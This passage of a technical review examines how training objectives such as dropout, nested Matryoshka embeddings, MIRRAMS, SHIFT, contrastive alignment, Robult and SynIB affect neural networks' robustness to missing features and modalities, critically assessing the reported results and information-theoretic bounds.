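The ambiguity is the information about Y that the decoder would gain from learning S. The bound still holds, but even a perfect decoder may not reach it. For the coin-toss feature that loses one reading in five, the ambiguity is 0.19 bit, because the feature provides 0.80 bit when lost readings are marked and 0.61 bit when they appear as unmarked zeros.

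Training can remove this ambiguity by changing the feature's values from 0 and 1 to −1 and +1. A zero can then only mean a missing value, and the decoder gets 0.80 bit again. But many networks use neurons that output zero whenever their weighted input is negative, so genuine zeros are common.

Another solution is to give the network the mask as an extra input. Ferrini, Lachi and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GNNs and Missing Features*, do this for graph neural networks, which classify linked items such as papers that cite one another. They fill the gaps with zeros as arbitrary placeholders that the model should learn to ignore. They also show that the pattern of gaps has no predictive value of its own if it depends on neither the label nor the missing values. Le Morvan and Varoquaux found that the mask can still be useful in that case.

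Filling in missing values with zeros, without marking them as missing, does less harm when nearly all the true values are zero. Ferrini and colleagues prove that deleting a share μ of binary entries at random loses at most μ × h(s) bits per entry, where s is the share of zeros and h is the binary entropy function. They use this bound to explain why models on standard citation datasets seem robust until more than 90% of the entries are missing, but it is too loose to explain this. In the Cora dataset, for example, each paper has 1,433 word indicators, 98.7% of them zero. The bound allows deleting half of them to lose up to 70 bits per paper, while the label, one of seven topics, has at most 2.8 bits. The robustness more likely comes from evidence repeated across words and linked papers.

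### How dropout weakens interactions

*Dropout as a Regularizer of Interaction Effects* (Lengerich, Xing and Caruana, 2021) analyses dropout by splitting a function into effects of single variables, pairs, triples and so on, rather than by using mutual information. A k-way interaction is the part of the effect of k variables that no smaller group of them can explain. For example, if bits take the values −1 and +1, the parity of k independent fair bits is their product, which is a pure k-way interaction.

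Dropout at rate p sets this product to zero unless all k inputs are kept. Its average over the random masks is therefore (1 − p)^k times its full value. At p = 0.5, a single-variable effect keeps half its strength and a four-way interaction keeps one sixteenth. Lengerich and colleagues show that the same factor applies to the gradients that adjust the network's weights, so dropout slows the learning of high-order interactions the most.

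"Dropout as a Regularizer of Interaction Effects" argues that the probability that an interaction among k variables survives dropout, (1 − p)^k at dropout rate p, offsets the rapid growth in the number of possible interactions. A dataset with 25 inputs has 25 single variables, 300 pairs and 2,300 triples. The two effects cancel only partly, since at p = 0.5 the number of possible interactions in this dataset multiplied by (1 − p)^k keeps rising up to eight-way interactions.

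A network trained with masking can still learn an interaction at full strength. A decoder that detects missing inputs can minimize the average squared error by outputting the full product when all k inputs are present and zero otherwise. But dropout software usually multiplies the surviving values by 1/(1 − p) during training, and a network that multiplies these enlarged values together learns a smaller coefficient to compensate. When it later receives all its inputs at their normal size, it outputs only (1 − p)^k times the correct value.

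Lengerich and colleagues tested how dropout affects spurious interactions by training networks on 1,500 examples of 25 random inputs and an unrelated random target, so any pattern the networks found was spurious. In networks with 32 neurons per hidden layer, dropout reduced high-order spurious interactions more than low-order ones, whether it hid inputs or hidden neurons. With 128 neurons per layer, hiding inputs worked equally well, but hiding neurons had little effect. The theory predicts this if a wide layer can represent the same interaction through many different groups of neurons.

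They then tested whether tasks with real interactions need less dropout. They took a standard set of messages from 20 online discussion groups and added k random numbers between 0 and 1 to each message. If all k exceeded 0.5, the correct answer became a 21st class. According to their main text, the best dropout rate fell from 0.375 for k = 1 to 0.25 for k = 2 and 0.125 for k = 3.

The detailed results are much less clear. For k = 3, accuracy was 39% without dropout, 41% at rates of 0.125 and 0.25, and 40% at 0.375 and 0.5, and it varied by one or two percentage points between runs. The appendix marks 0.25 rather than 0.125 as the best rate. The task is also a mild test, because each added number is informative on its own. A single value below 0.5 rules out the new class. Using the parity of the k numbers would have tested the theory more directly. On a dataset of bicycle rentals in New York,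 where demand depends on combinations of factors such as hour and day, the best dropout rate was zero.

### Dropout in COPY and XOR networks

Proca, Rosas and colleagues (2024) measured redundancy directly in *Synergistic information supports modality integration and flexible learning in neural networks*. They trained networks with two hidden layers of ten neurons on two tasks, each with two binary inputs. In the COPY task, the answer is the first input and the second is irrelevant. In the XOR task, the network has to combine both. They used dropout rates of 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 and compared 20 networks per condition.

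Dropout increased redundancy in the hidden layers for both tasks. It also made COPY networks discard more information about the irrelevant input, while XOR networks kept information about both inputs. The researchers measured redundancy with respect to the next layer's activity, not the correct answer, and averaged over pairs of neurons. The increase is therefore not directly comparable with the smaller one Gutknecht and colleagues found for digit labels.

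Proca and colleagues then removed neurons from the trained networks, starting with either the most or the least synergistic. After training with dropout, COPY networks kept working until more than half of their neurons were removed. XOR networks could also lose more of their least synergistic neurons than without dropout, but their performance still fell quickly when the most synergistic ones were removed first.

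A network can compute XOR without being this fragile. Two hidden neurons are enough for the task, so a layer of ten has room for five copies of each. At a dropout rate of 0.5, at least one copy of each would survive 94% of the time. Either training did not produce these copies, or removing neurons in order of synergy eliminated all the copies of one kind early. Random failures would be less selective, so the experiment probably overstates their damage.

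### Nested subsets

Some models only need to work with subsets chosen in advance. Kusupati, Bhatt and colleagues (2022), in *Matryoshka Representation Learning*, introduced a method named after Russian nesting dolls. It trains a network to make good predictions from the first few features, the first several and so on up to the full set. The training loss is

sum over chosen lengths n of c_n × loss when predicting Y from B_1, …, B_n

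where the c_n are weights. In the basic version, each length has its own classifier, so the decoder always knows which features it has. If each length is half the next, a set of 1,024 features needs only about ten terms instead of one for every subset.

The main use today is in *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent texts so that software can search for similar ones. Shorter lists take up less storage and are faster to compare. *When Is 0.1% Enough?* (Kisako, Tsukagoshi and Sasano, 2026) names Gemini Embedding and Qwen3-Embedding among current models trained this way. Some developers train only a few lengths, such as 64 and 1,024 in the patent-search model *X-Embedding* (2026). In *Natural Language Code Retrieval for 1C:Enterprise* (2026), a model that finds program code kept 99.9% of its search quality with the first 256 of its 768 numbers, 93.5% with the first 64 and 83.9% with the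 first 32.

A network that performs well using only its first features may still fail when random features are lost. Suppose the target is one bit, and training uses the first feature, B_1, alone and then together with the second, B_2. The training loss is zero if both features copy the target, but it is also zero if B_1 copies the target and B_2 is noise. In the second case, losing B_1 removes all information about the target. The method encourages the network to put the most important information in the early features but does not require the later ones to repeat it.

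In *Peeling the Matryoshka*, Kim and Joe (2026) compared equal-sized subsets of features in three such models. They embedded terms from a topic hierarchy and counted how many of each term's ten nearest neighbours belonged to the same category. In all three models, the first features did better than a random selection or the last features, especially when the subset was small. This comparison does not show how much a model loses when random features fail.

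Even for shortening embeddings, the benefit of nested training depends on the model. Kisako and colleagues reduced embeddings to 1% of their original storage by keeping only the first numbers and storing them at lower precision. Qwen3-Embedding kept 95.1% of its search score. gte-Qwen2, which had no nested training, kept 96.0%, while Nomic, which had it, kept only 66.0%. The comparison is unfair to Nomic because its full embeddings have only 768 numbers, while the others have several thousand. Kisako and colleagues cite a study by Takeshita and colleagues in which models without nested training matched or beat models with it after moderate shortening, though nested training could help after severe shortening.

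Kusupati and colleagues also tested robustness on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that image classifiers tend to get wrong. Nested training improved accuracy by 0.6 percentage points, a relative gain of 20%, so accuracy remained below 4%. The photographs were intact, so the result is not evidence about missing features.

### The MIRRAMS conditions

Hospitals or banks may record different information at different times, so the values missing when a model is in use may not match those missing during training. Lee, Kang and Kim (2025), in *MIRRAMS*, address this problem for tables of data. Let X be a row from the training table, with whatever gaps it already has, and let X′ be the same row after randomly hiding more values. The network's prediction f is a list of class probabilities. Lee and colleagues want four approximate equalities to hold, which form a chain:

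I(X;Y) ≈ I(f(X);Y) ≈ I(f(X);f(X′)) ≈ I(f(X′);Y) ≈ I(X′;Y)

The first and last equalities require the predictions to preserve the information their inputs provide about the label. The middle equalities require the two predictions to share only this information.

The two ends of the chain do not depend on the network. All four equalities can hold exactly only if I(X;Y) = I(X′;Y), meaning the extra hiding loses no information about the label. Lee and colleagues assume this is approximately true and use it to drop the fourth condition. In effect, they assume that the columns of the table are redundant. The assumption would fail if the label were the XOR of two columns or depended on a single column.

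They turn the first two conditions into a training loss with the identity

H(Y|f(X)) = H(Y|X) + average divergence between P(Y|X) and P(Y|f(X))

The first term on the right is fixed by the data. The second equals the information about the label that the prediction loses, so reducing it brings I(f(X);Y) closer to I(X;Y). In practice, this means minimising the ordinary cross-entropy loss on the training examples. The same argument for X′ gives the cross-entropy on masked rows, which is the quantity in the masking bound.

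The third condition leads to a *consistency loss*. The network first predicts a class from X. If it assigns that class a probability of at least 95%, the loss treats the class as the correct answer for X′ and penalises the network for giving it a low probability there. The full loss is

cross-entropy on X + 15 × cross-entropy on X′ + 15 × consistency loss

The derivation of the consistency loss assumes that the network already predicts nearly all the training labels correctly. The predicted class is then almost always the true label, so the consistency loss nearly repeats the masked cross-entropy on the confident rows. Lee and colleagues acknowledge the similarity and argue that the extra weight on confident rows helps the network learn harder rows. The consistency loss has a clearer role when some rows have no label, because the masked cross-entropy can't use those rows.

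### What MIRRAMS gains over masking alone

Lee and colleagues tested the method on ten yes-or-no prediction tasks, including income, bank marketing, spam and the biodegradability of chemicals. The tables had between 200 and 45,211 rows and between 8 and 783 columns. The method hid each value with probability 0.2 and replaced it with a learned marker that identified it to the network as missing. They compared the method with logistic regression, a simple neural network, three methods based on decision trees (random forests, XGBoost and CatBoost) and three neural networks designed for tables (SAINT, TabTransformer and SwitchTab).

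The researchers deleted 0%, 15% or 30% of the values in the training and test data. The score is the probability, in percent, that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing gives 50. The table shows average scores over the ten tasks when a value's chance of being deleted could depend on the values that remained visible.

| Missing in training | Missing in testing | MIRRAMS | Best competitor |
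|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 91.88 | 91.17 (XGBoost) |
| 0% | 30% | 87.58 | 83.96 (CatBoost) |
| 15% | 0% | 90.14 | 90.31 (XGBoost) |
| 30% | 30% | 87.08 | 86.16 (XGBoost) |

MIRRAMS has its largest advantage, 3.6 points, when the training data are complete and the test data are not. It was trained on rows with masked values, but most of its competitors were not. XGBoost scored 75.33 in this case, but 86.16 when its training data also had missing values. A fairer test would have trained every method on the same randomly masked rows.

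Ablations, which remove one part of the method at a time, show that the other parts add little to masking. With complete data, the full method averaged 91.88. The average fell to 91.35 without the consistency loss, with only ordinary and masked cross-entropy remaining, and to 90.81 without the masked cross-entropy.

The two losses differed more in their effect on scores when data were incomplete. Lee and colleagues varied the weights of the losses on three of the tasks. With 15% of the training values missing, adding the masked cross-entropy raised the scores by 0.6 to 5.2 points, while adding the consistency loss raised them by 0.01 to 0.24 points. On the income data, the consistency loss changed the scores by at most 0.04 points, less than the typical variation between runs with different random starts. Most of the gain in robustness therefore comes from masking, and the mutual-information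 conditions mainly provide a justification for using masking.

Masking some extra values mattered more than how many were masked. On the biodegradability data, with 15% of values missing in training and 30% in testing, the score was 85.2 without extra masking and between 87.4 and 89.3 when the method masked 10% to 40% of the values.

Lee and colleagues also removed 15% or 30% of the training labels and compared MIRRAMS with SAINT and SwitchTab. MIRRAMS had the best average over the ten tasks, but SAINT did better on the bank data in every setting.

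A network also can't learn from random masking what a real gap indicates about the missing value. If people with high incomes often refuse to report them, a gap is evidence of a high income. MIRRAMS uses the same marker for these gaps and for the ones it adds at random, which weakens that evidence. It still beat its competitors on average in simulations where missingness depended on the missing values themselves.

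### Varying the number of missing features

A fixed masking rate mostly produces subsets of similar size. With 197 features and a rate of 0.2, for example, nearly all draws hide between 25 and 55 features. *SHIFT* (Yavuz, Erdur and colleagues, 2026) varies the number much more. For each patient, it draws the number of hidden features uniformly between zero and a maximum share f of all features, then chooses at random which ones to hide. Its transformer network uses a mask to exclude missing features from its calculations.

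If this method hid learned features with f = 1, every number of remaining features would be equally likely, and the objective would reward degeneracy for a given I(Y;B). With f = 0.5, at least half of the features always remain. Information that can be recovered only from almost half of the features then has the same weight as information that one feature provides alone, so the objective encourages full copies less.

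SHIFT uses genetic data to predict how long cancer patients will survive, but hospitals differ in which genes they measure. Yavuz and colleagues trained it on 420 patients with a brain cancer and 470 with a lung cancer, then tested it on patients from other sources. Three of the four test groups had all the features, but the fourth, a group of lung cancer patients from the United States, was missing 175 of the 197. The score is the probability that the model correctly ranks two patients by risk, and guessing gives 0.5. Each score below comes from averaging the predictions of five models.

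| Maximum share hidden (f) | Brain, first group | Brain, German group | Lung, complete data | Lung, 89% missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.548 | 0.501 | 0.597 | 0.555 |
| 0.25 | 0.567 | 0.560 | 0.573 | 0.559 |
| 0.5 | 0.583 | 0.567 | 0.602 | 0.570 |
| 0.75 | 0.592 | 0.559 | 0.512 | 0.542 |
| 1 | 0.564 | 0.570 | 0.544 | 0.536 |

Masking improved the scores on both groups of brain cancer patients at every setting, even though no features were missing. It must therefore have helped in some other way, perhaps by making the network less dependent on patterns specific to the training hospitals. For lung cancer, moderate masking raised the scores slightly and heavy masking lowered them.

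In the last column, training with f = 0.5 gave the best score on patients with only 22 of the 197 features, although it always left at least 99 visible. Training with f = 1 included subsets as small as 22, but the score was lower than without masking. These results do not show that a network must be trained on the amount of missing data it will face. On the same patients, a standard statistical model that filled the gaps with average values also scored 0.570.

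These differences are all uncertain because each test group had only 93 to 138 patients, and Yavuz and colleagues did not test every comparison for statistical significance. They also chose f = 0.5 because it performed most consistently in this comparison, which included the test groups. Choosing by validation scores from the training data would have given f = 0.25 for both cancers, but that setting did worse than no masking on the lung cancer patients with complete data.

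## Objectives for missing sensors and modalities

SHIFT and standard dropout hide features at random, but when a camera fails, all the features computed from its picture disappear together. Random masking almost never produces this case. If an alarm computes 20 features from its camera and masking hides each with probability 0.5, all 20 disappear in about one draw in a million. Systems that combine several *modalities* (input channels such as images, sound and text) therefore often use objectives that treat each modality as a unit. Some train the network to extract the same information from each modality, so that one can stand in for another. Others train it to depend on the combination.

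### Contrastive alignment

*Contrastive alignment* trains one encoder per modality to give similar features to inputs that belong together. Take a batch of N photographs and their N captions. For each photograph, the network assigns every caption a probability proportional to exp(similarity/τ), where τ is a positive constant. The InfoNCE loss is the average of log₂(1/p), where p is the probability of the photograph's own caption. If Z_1 and Z_2 are the features from the two encoders, then

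I(Z_1;Z_2) ≥ log₂N − InfoNCE loss

Lowering the contrastive loss raises a lower bound on the information that the two sets of features share. Suppose they share one bit, whether the animal is a cat or a dog. In a batch of 1,024, about 512 captions fit each photograph, so the loss is about 9 bits and the bound is about log₂(1,024) − 9 = 1 bit. *Dependency, Compression, and Synergy* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveys 170 recent works and treats CLIP, which learned from 400 million image-text pairs, as the standard example of this approach.

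Alignment preserves information that both modalities contain, so either can supply it when the other is missing. But a detail that only one modality contains doesn't help match the pairs. If the photographs show whether each animal is young and the captions never mention it, encoding age does not raise the bound. An encoder with room for only one bit will keep the species and drop the age, even if age is the target. The loss also doesn't measure whether the shared information is relevant to the target.

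Perfect alignment can hurt even when no modality is missing. If the two encoders always produce identical features, those features carry no more information about the target than the less informative modality does. If the photograph carries 2 bits about the target and the caption carries 1, at least 1 bit is lost. Wen and colleagues' survey includes a proof of this kind by Jiang and colleagues. It also includes a proof by Liang and colleagues that contrastive learning gets worse as more of the relevant information is in only one modality.

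### The mutual-redundancy assumption

In their multi-view information bottleneck, Federici and colleagues stated the assumption under which discarding unshared details is safe. Two views V_1 and V_2 are *mutually redundant* for the target if

I(Y;V_1|V_2) = I(Y;V_2|V_1) = 0

By the chain rule, each view then carries all the information about Y that the pair carries. The degree of redundancy between the views is 2 and the degree of vulnerability is 0, so the data are already robust to the loss of either view, and training only has to preserve that robustness.

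Under this assumption, whatever appears in only one view is irrelevant to the target, and the encoders can remove it without seeing any labels. The training loss is

−I(Z_1;Z_2) + β × D

where D measures how differently the two encoders distribute their features when they receive matching views. The information term preserves what the views share, and a larger β removes more of the rest.

If the assumption is false, the same penalty removes useful evidence. When the target is both the animal's species and its age, the features that are optimal under this loss keep only the species. In the XOR task, the two views are independent, so the loss does not reward the encoders for keeping any information.

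Federici and colleagues found a milder version of the problem with photographs and their user-supplied tags. A large β greatly improved classification when few photographs had labels, but slightly reduced accuracy when all the labels were available. They think accuracy probably fell because tags and photographs are not fully redundant. For other data, they enforced redundancy by pairing photographs and sketches from the same class.

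Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. They also prove that if one representation keeps less information about the input than another, there is always some target that the fuller representation is informative about and the smaller one is not.

### Robult

*Robult* (Nguyen, Kamboj and Do, 2025) aims to keep both kinds of information. It assumes that every training example has all its modalities but only some examples have labels. Modalities may be missing when the model is in use.

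Each modality has an encoder that produces features H_i, and a fusion network computes joint features from all the modalities. A shared module converts H_i into features Z_i and the joint features into a fused version F. A separate module for each modality converts H_i into further features U_i. When every modality is present, the classifier uses the joint features directly. Otherwise, it makes one prediction for each available modality from Z_i and U_i, and the system combines these predictions.

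An *alignment loss* is meant to capture redundant information by raising I(F;Z_i). It resembles InfoNCE, but it also matches the fused features of one example with the single-modality features of other examples that have the same label. Two different examples of a class have little in common except the class, so the information they share is at most about I(Y;Z_i). Raising this shared information therefore pushes each modality to predict the label by itself. The derivation by Nguyen and colleagues drops a constant from the bound, so the resulting bound can never exceed zero, but this doesn't affect training.

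For unlabelled examples, the classifier's own predictions determine which pairs match. Early predictions are unreliable, so a pair gets more weight when its similarity is close to the average for known matches, which limits the effect of wrong predictions.

A *reconstruction loss* is meant to preserve unique information. A small network rebuilds H_i from Z_i and U_i, and reducing its error lowers the uncertainty H(H_i|Z_i,U_i). The loss also trains the modules that compute U_i, so U_i can keep details that alignment would remove from Z_i, but not details that the encoder has already dropped from H_i. The loss doesn't distinguish relevant details from irrelevant ones, and nothing prevents U_i from repeating Z_i. A third loss, an ordinary supervised one, has to make the features useful for predicting the target.

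Nguyen and colleagues illustrate synergy with a target that is a simple function of two modalities but a complicated function of one. Strictly, this target involves no synergy, because the one modality already determines it. But the example does show that, through alignment, fused features can guide an encoder towards information that is present in its modality but hard to extract.

They tested the method on five datasets. CMU-MOSI and CMU-MOSEI contain video clips with text, sound and images, rated for positive or negative sentiment. The other three combine text and images, and are used to identify film genres (MM-IMDb), 101 kinds of food (UPMC Food-101) and hateful memes. Only 5% of the training examples had labels. They compared the method with GMC, which also uses contrastive alignment; ActionMAE, which learns to reconstruct a missing modality's features; Prompt-Trans, which adapts a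 pretrained transformer; and separate networks for each modality. The table gives accuracy for food. For memes, it gives the probability, in percent, of ranking a hateful example above a harmless one, where guessing gives 50.

| Task and input | Robult | GMC | ActionMAE | Prompt-Trans | Separate networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food, text only | 43.5 | 39.5 | 19.6 | 15.1 | 32.1 |
| Food, image only | 41.5 | 38.2 | 13.2 | 11.1 | 29.6 |
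| Food, both | 44.6 | 41.0 | 35.8 | 43.2 | 13.8 |
| Memes, text only | 62.3 | 61.7 | 52.8 | 51.1 | 58.4 |
| Memes, image only | 59.6 | 52.8 | 50.8 | 47.5 | 52.4 |
| Memes, both | 63.2 | 61.6 | 54.2 | 63.5 | 61.8 |

On the food task, Robult and Prompt-Trans perform nearly equally with both modalities, but when either is missing, Prompt-Trans loses about 30 percentage points while Robult loses one to three. GMC's losses are equally small, so most of the protection probably comes from alignment in general rather than anything specific to Robult.

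The sentiment results are weaker. On CMU-MOSEI, Robult's predictions from text had a correlation of 0.459 with the true ratings, compared with 0.383 for a separate text network. From pictures alone, Robult and GMC both had a correlation of about 0.20. On the smaller CMU-MOSI, no method reached a correlation of 0.15 from a single modality.

Robult's advantage also depends on how scarce labels are. For memes with only the image, it led the best competitor by 6.8 points with 5% of the labels, trailed by 0.4 with half, and led by 1.2 with all of them. In the 5% setting, the separate networks learned only from labelled examples, whereas Robult also used the other 95%, so part of its lead there comes from unlabelled data rather than robustness to missing modalities.

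Removing one loss at a time from the meme classifier, again with 5% of the labels, supports this reading.

| Loss removed | Text only | Image only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.3 | 59.6 | 63.2 |
| Reconstruction | 59.0 | 58.2 | 61.8 |
| Alignment of labelled pairs | 60.5 | 58.8 | 63.4 |
| Alignment of unlabelled pairs | 57.6 | 56.6 | 58.2 |
| Supervised loss | 52.8 | 51.8 | 53.8 |

Apart from the supervised loss, aligning the unlabelled pairs matters most, and it helps as much with both modalities as with one. Nguyen and colleagues argue that removing reconstruction is especially harmful when only one modality is available, which would make sense if reconstruction preserves unique information. The evidence is mixed, since removing it caused the largest drop on memes for text alone, but on CMU-MOSI it lowered accuracy by 6.4 points with all three modalities and by 3.3 to 5.7 points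 with one.

They also checked that the alignment loss aligned each modality's features with the fused features. On CMU-MOSI, it raised the estimated mutual information between the text features and the fused features from 0.05 to 0.31, with similar increases for sound and pictures. The fused features' entropy was 2.04 on the same scale, so each modality still shared only a small part of their information.

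### SynIB and the case for synergy

Some tasks need the combination of modalities. A cheerful sentence may be sarcastic only in a flat voice, and neither the words nor the voice reveals this alone. Wen and colleagues describe a study by Yu and colleagues in which one model scored about 89% at detecting sarcasm when the modalities were redundant, but only about 24% when the sarcasm lay in their combination. (The score, F1, combines the share of sarcastic examples found with the share of detections that are correct.)

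Kontras, Gagaleska and colleagues (2026), in *SynIB*, designed an objective for such cases. During training, the network makes a prediction from the intact modalities and further predictions with part of one modality replaced by noise. The loss is

cross-entropy on intact inputs + λ × average divergence of the masked predictions from a uniform guess

For a yes-or-no question, a prediction of 50% made with one modality masked incurs no penalty, while a prediction of 99% incurs a penalty of 0.92λ bits. The network therefore does best when it is confident with both modalities and uncertain when one is masked.

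The noise can replace either randomly chosen features or features selected by a learned mask. The mask finds the features that a single-modality predictor relies on, keeps those, and replaces the rest. If the network is still confident, it is probably relying on clues that don't require combining modalities.

The theoretical justification for SynIB is that its objective raises an approximation to a lower bound on I(X_1;Y|X_2), the information about Y that X_1 adds to X_2. This information is lost when X_1 is missing, and the degree of vulnerability sums losses of this kind, so SynIB encourages what a robustness objective would penalise. I(X_1;Y|X_2) also includes unique information, so the objective does not isolate synergy.

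Kontras and colleagues built a dataset to see why ordinary training fails. In this dataset, 10% of the examples were XOR problems, and one modality was enough for the rest. The ordinary network memorised the XOR examples and was 50% accurate on new ones, the same as guessing. With SynIB, accuracy on new XOR examples was 89% using learned masks and 87% using random ones.

In another experiment, one modality contained a false clue that matched the label during training but not during testing. When the clue was fully reliable in training, the ordinary network scored 50% on the test and SynIB with learned masks scored 83%. An objective that rewards redundancy could hurt here, because the false clue looks like a useful backup in the training data.

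On real data, Kontras and colleagues selected the test examples that every single-modality model got wrong. With learned masks, SynIB beat the best competitor on these examples by 7.8 percentage points for sarcasm, 3.6 for humour and 3.0 for hateful memes. On the full test sets, it gained 3.8 points for sarcasm and 0.3 for memes, and was within one point of the best competitor for humour. Some of the selected examples may simply be mislabelled or difficult, so they are only an approximate test of synergy.

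These tests used intact inputs, but the objective implies how a network should behave when a modality is missing. In the XOR task, uncertainty is the correct response, and a user could take it as a sign not to rely on the prediction. If the two modalities are copies, the remaining one still gives the answer. But a network that detects the masking can minimise the SynIB loss by guessing 50%, in which case the frozen decoder has learned to ignore the remaining modality.

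### Both aims as weights in one objective

Wen and colleagues place these methods in a single objective for two modalities X_1 and X_2 with separately encoded features Z_1 and Z_2. Training maximises

−a_1 I(X_1;Z_1) − a_2 I(X_2;Z_2) + b_R × redundant + b_1 × unique to Z_1 + b_2 × unique to Z_2 + b_S × synergistic

The a terms penalize every bit the encoders keep, and the b terms reward the four kinds of information about the target. If all four rewards are equal, the objective becomes the ordinary information bottleneck, which compresses the input while keeping information about the target of any kind.

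Hiding whole modalities during training rewards some kinds of information more than others. If each of two modalities is kept independently with probability 0.7, redundant information is available with probability 0.91 because either modality can supply it, unique information with probability 0.7 because it needs its own modality, and synergistic information with probability 0.49 because it needs both. An ideal version of SynIB, in which masking removes a whole modality and the network's probabilities are correct, reverses this order. It subtracts λ from a reward of 1 for each mask under which the network is still confident. Redundant information makes the network confident under both masks, unique information under one and synergistic information under neither, so the rewards are 1 − 2λ, 1 − λ and 1.

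| Training | Redundant | Unique | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both modalities always present | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Each modality hidden with probability 0.3 | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| Ideal SynIB, λ = 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Ideal SynIB, λ = 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |

Ideal SynIB is thus Pinchaud's objective applied to two groups of features, with a negative weight on each group alone.

Wen and colleagues found no method that mainly rewards redundancy. They place Robult closest to the methods that favour unique information, despite its emphasis on redundancy. Pinchaud's objective does not mainly reward redundancy either, because it rewards a redundant bit at most twice as much as a unique one. Wen and colleagues expect an objective that strongly favours redundancy to reduce the harm from a missing modality, but only where each modality carries information about the target on its own. In the XOR task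 neither modality does, so the redundant term stays at zero whatever its weight.

They suggest a negative reward for synergy in safety-critical systems with unreliable sensors, but this would not solve this problem. It would discourage the network from relying on the combination, but as they point out, it would not turn synergistic information into redundant information. For XOR, the network would lose its ability to do the task.

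The right weights therefore depend on the data, and Wen and colleagues recommend measuring the kinds of information before choosing a method. Missing modalities can distort that measurement. In a clinical study by Choi and colleagues that Wen and colleagues describe, correcting for why some data were missing lowered the estimate of the unique diagnostic information in chest X-rays from 5% to 1.8%.

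### Removing redundancy before a noisy channel

Fu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-modal Task-oriented Communications with Redundancy-aware Representations*, reduce the redundancy between modalities and still aim for robustness. Their system sends features of text, sound and video over a radio link to a receiver that predicts sentiment. It compresses each modality separately, fuses the results, and sends a short list of numbers, usually 50. The training loss includes

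I(Z_text;Z_sound) + I(Z_text;Z_video) + I(Z_sound;Z_video)

as a penalty. To estimate each term, a second network tries to distinguish features from the same clip from features of different clips, while the encoders learn to make this impossible.

The system worked well on very noisy links, even though training included only signals at least as strong as the noise. With a signal a quarter as strong as the noise, its F1 score for distinguishing positive from negative clips in CMU-MOSEI was 79.4%, compared with 66.0% for T-DeepSC, an earlier neural system. On CMU-MOSI, with a fluctuating and even weaker signal, its accuracy was 73.6%, compared with 63.3%.

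It isn't clear how much the redundancy penalty contributed. Fu and colleagues tested how the penalty affected the second network's ability to match the modalities, but not how it affected the accuracy of sentiment predictions. Training with simulated noise and the additional compression could explain the improvement. With the penalty, the second network did no better than guessing, which suggests that the features were nearly independent. But its score gives only a lower bound on the shared information, so a stronger network might have detected more.

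A system can remove redundancy between modalities and still be robust if failures happen after fusion and the encoder can add its own protection. Suppose a camera reports bits a and b, and a microphone reports a and c. Sending all four bits as reported protects a but not b or c. Sending a, b, c and their parity also takes four bits, and lets the receiver recover any one that is lost.

This doesn't help if the camera breaks before the system encodes its picture. The microphone still picks up a, so the system has to lose only b. But if training has removed a from the microphone's features because the camera already provided it, the system loses both.

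## The redundancy that ordinary training produces

Ordinary networks often keep working after losing many features, even when they weren't trained to. The objectives described so far therefore have to improve on ordinary networks, not on networks with no redundancy.

### Copies in the last layer of wide networks

Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues (2021) trained wide image classifiers in an early study of this baseline, *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks*. They then kept a random group of neurons in the last hidden layer and set the others to zero, repeating this for 500 random groups of each size. They did not retrain anything afterwards, so the decoder was frozen.

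Above a critical size, a group did about as well as a complete network whose last layer had only that many neurons.

| Task | Neurons in the layer | Critical group size |
|---|---|---|
| Is a handwritten digit odd or even? | 512 | about 50 |
| CIFAR10 (small photographs, 10 classes) | 512 | about 100 |
| CIFAR100 (small photographs, 100 classes) | 1,024 | about 200 |

Above that size, the error of a group of n neurons was roughly

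E + c/√n

where c is a constant and E is the error of 20 full-width networks averaged together. Four times as many neurons therefore halve the excess error.

Doimo and colleagues attribute this to copying. A network first uses extra neurons to learn new features, but once it has learned enough features, further neurons repeat them. To test this, they fitted a linear function that predicts every neuron in the layer from a random group of neurons. For groups above the critical size, the predictions were almost perfect, and the small errors were nearly uncorrelated between neurons. Each large group therefore holds the same features plus independent noise, which averaging reduces.

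The square-root law is weaker evidence for copying. Averaging n independent errors divides the noise in a network's output by √n, but the number of extra mistakes should shrink faster, in proportion to 1/n, because a little noise near the boundary between two classes corrects almost as many answers as it spoils. Doimo and colleagues mention that Geiger, Jacot and colleagues found this faster rate in networks trained without weight decay.

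*Weight decay* is a small penalty on the squares of a network's weights, and the copies appeared only in networks trained with it. A small example suggests one reason. Let Y be −1 or +1, let B_1 and B_2 be exact copies of Y, and let the decoder output the sign of a weighted sum. The sums ½B_1 + ½B_2 and 3B_1 − 2B_2 both equal Y. If B_1 is stuck at zero, the first sum becomes ½Y and still has the right sign, but the second becomes −2Y and always has the wrong sign. The squared weights total 0.5 in the first decoder and 13 in the second, so weight decay favours the first, which still works without B_1. This probably doesn't explain the whole effect, because weight decay also changed the features. Without it, the errors in predicting one neuron from others remained much more correlated.

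The copies also required the network to classify every training image correctly. One CIFAR10 network reached this point after about 160 passes through the training data. Further training still improved the copies, and over the next 20 passes, random groups of 128 and 256 of the network's neurons also reached zero training error.

Widening only the last layer did not produce this redundancy when the rest of the network was too narrow to fit the training data. On ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs in 1,000 classes, a network with 8,192 neurons in its last layer still misclassified about 8% of its training images. It had no copies in this sense, and even half of the layer could not reconstruct the rest. This strong form of redundancy may therefore exist only in networks that are large for their task.

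### Spare directions in image-text models

A weaker form of redundancy does not require a perfect fit. Grzywaczewski, Płudowski and Biecek (2026), in *Your CLIP has 164 dimensions of noise*, took the embeddings of CLIP and similar models and removed either the directions in which the embeddings vary least or an equal number of random directions. They classified ImageNet photographs by comparing each one's embedding with the embeddings of the class names, so they had no classifier to retrain. The table gives the percentage of photographs for which the right class was among the top five.

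| Model | Directions removed | Intact | Low-variance directions removed | Random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 164 of 768 | 91.2 | 91.1 | 89.3 |
| SigLIP2 ViT-B/16 | 185 of 768 | 88.0 | 88.0 | 85.2 |
| SigLIP2 ViT-L/16 | 405 of 1,024 | 89.0 | 88.4 | 83.9 |

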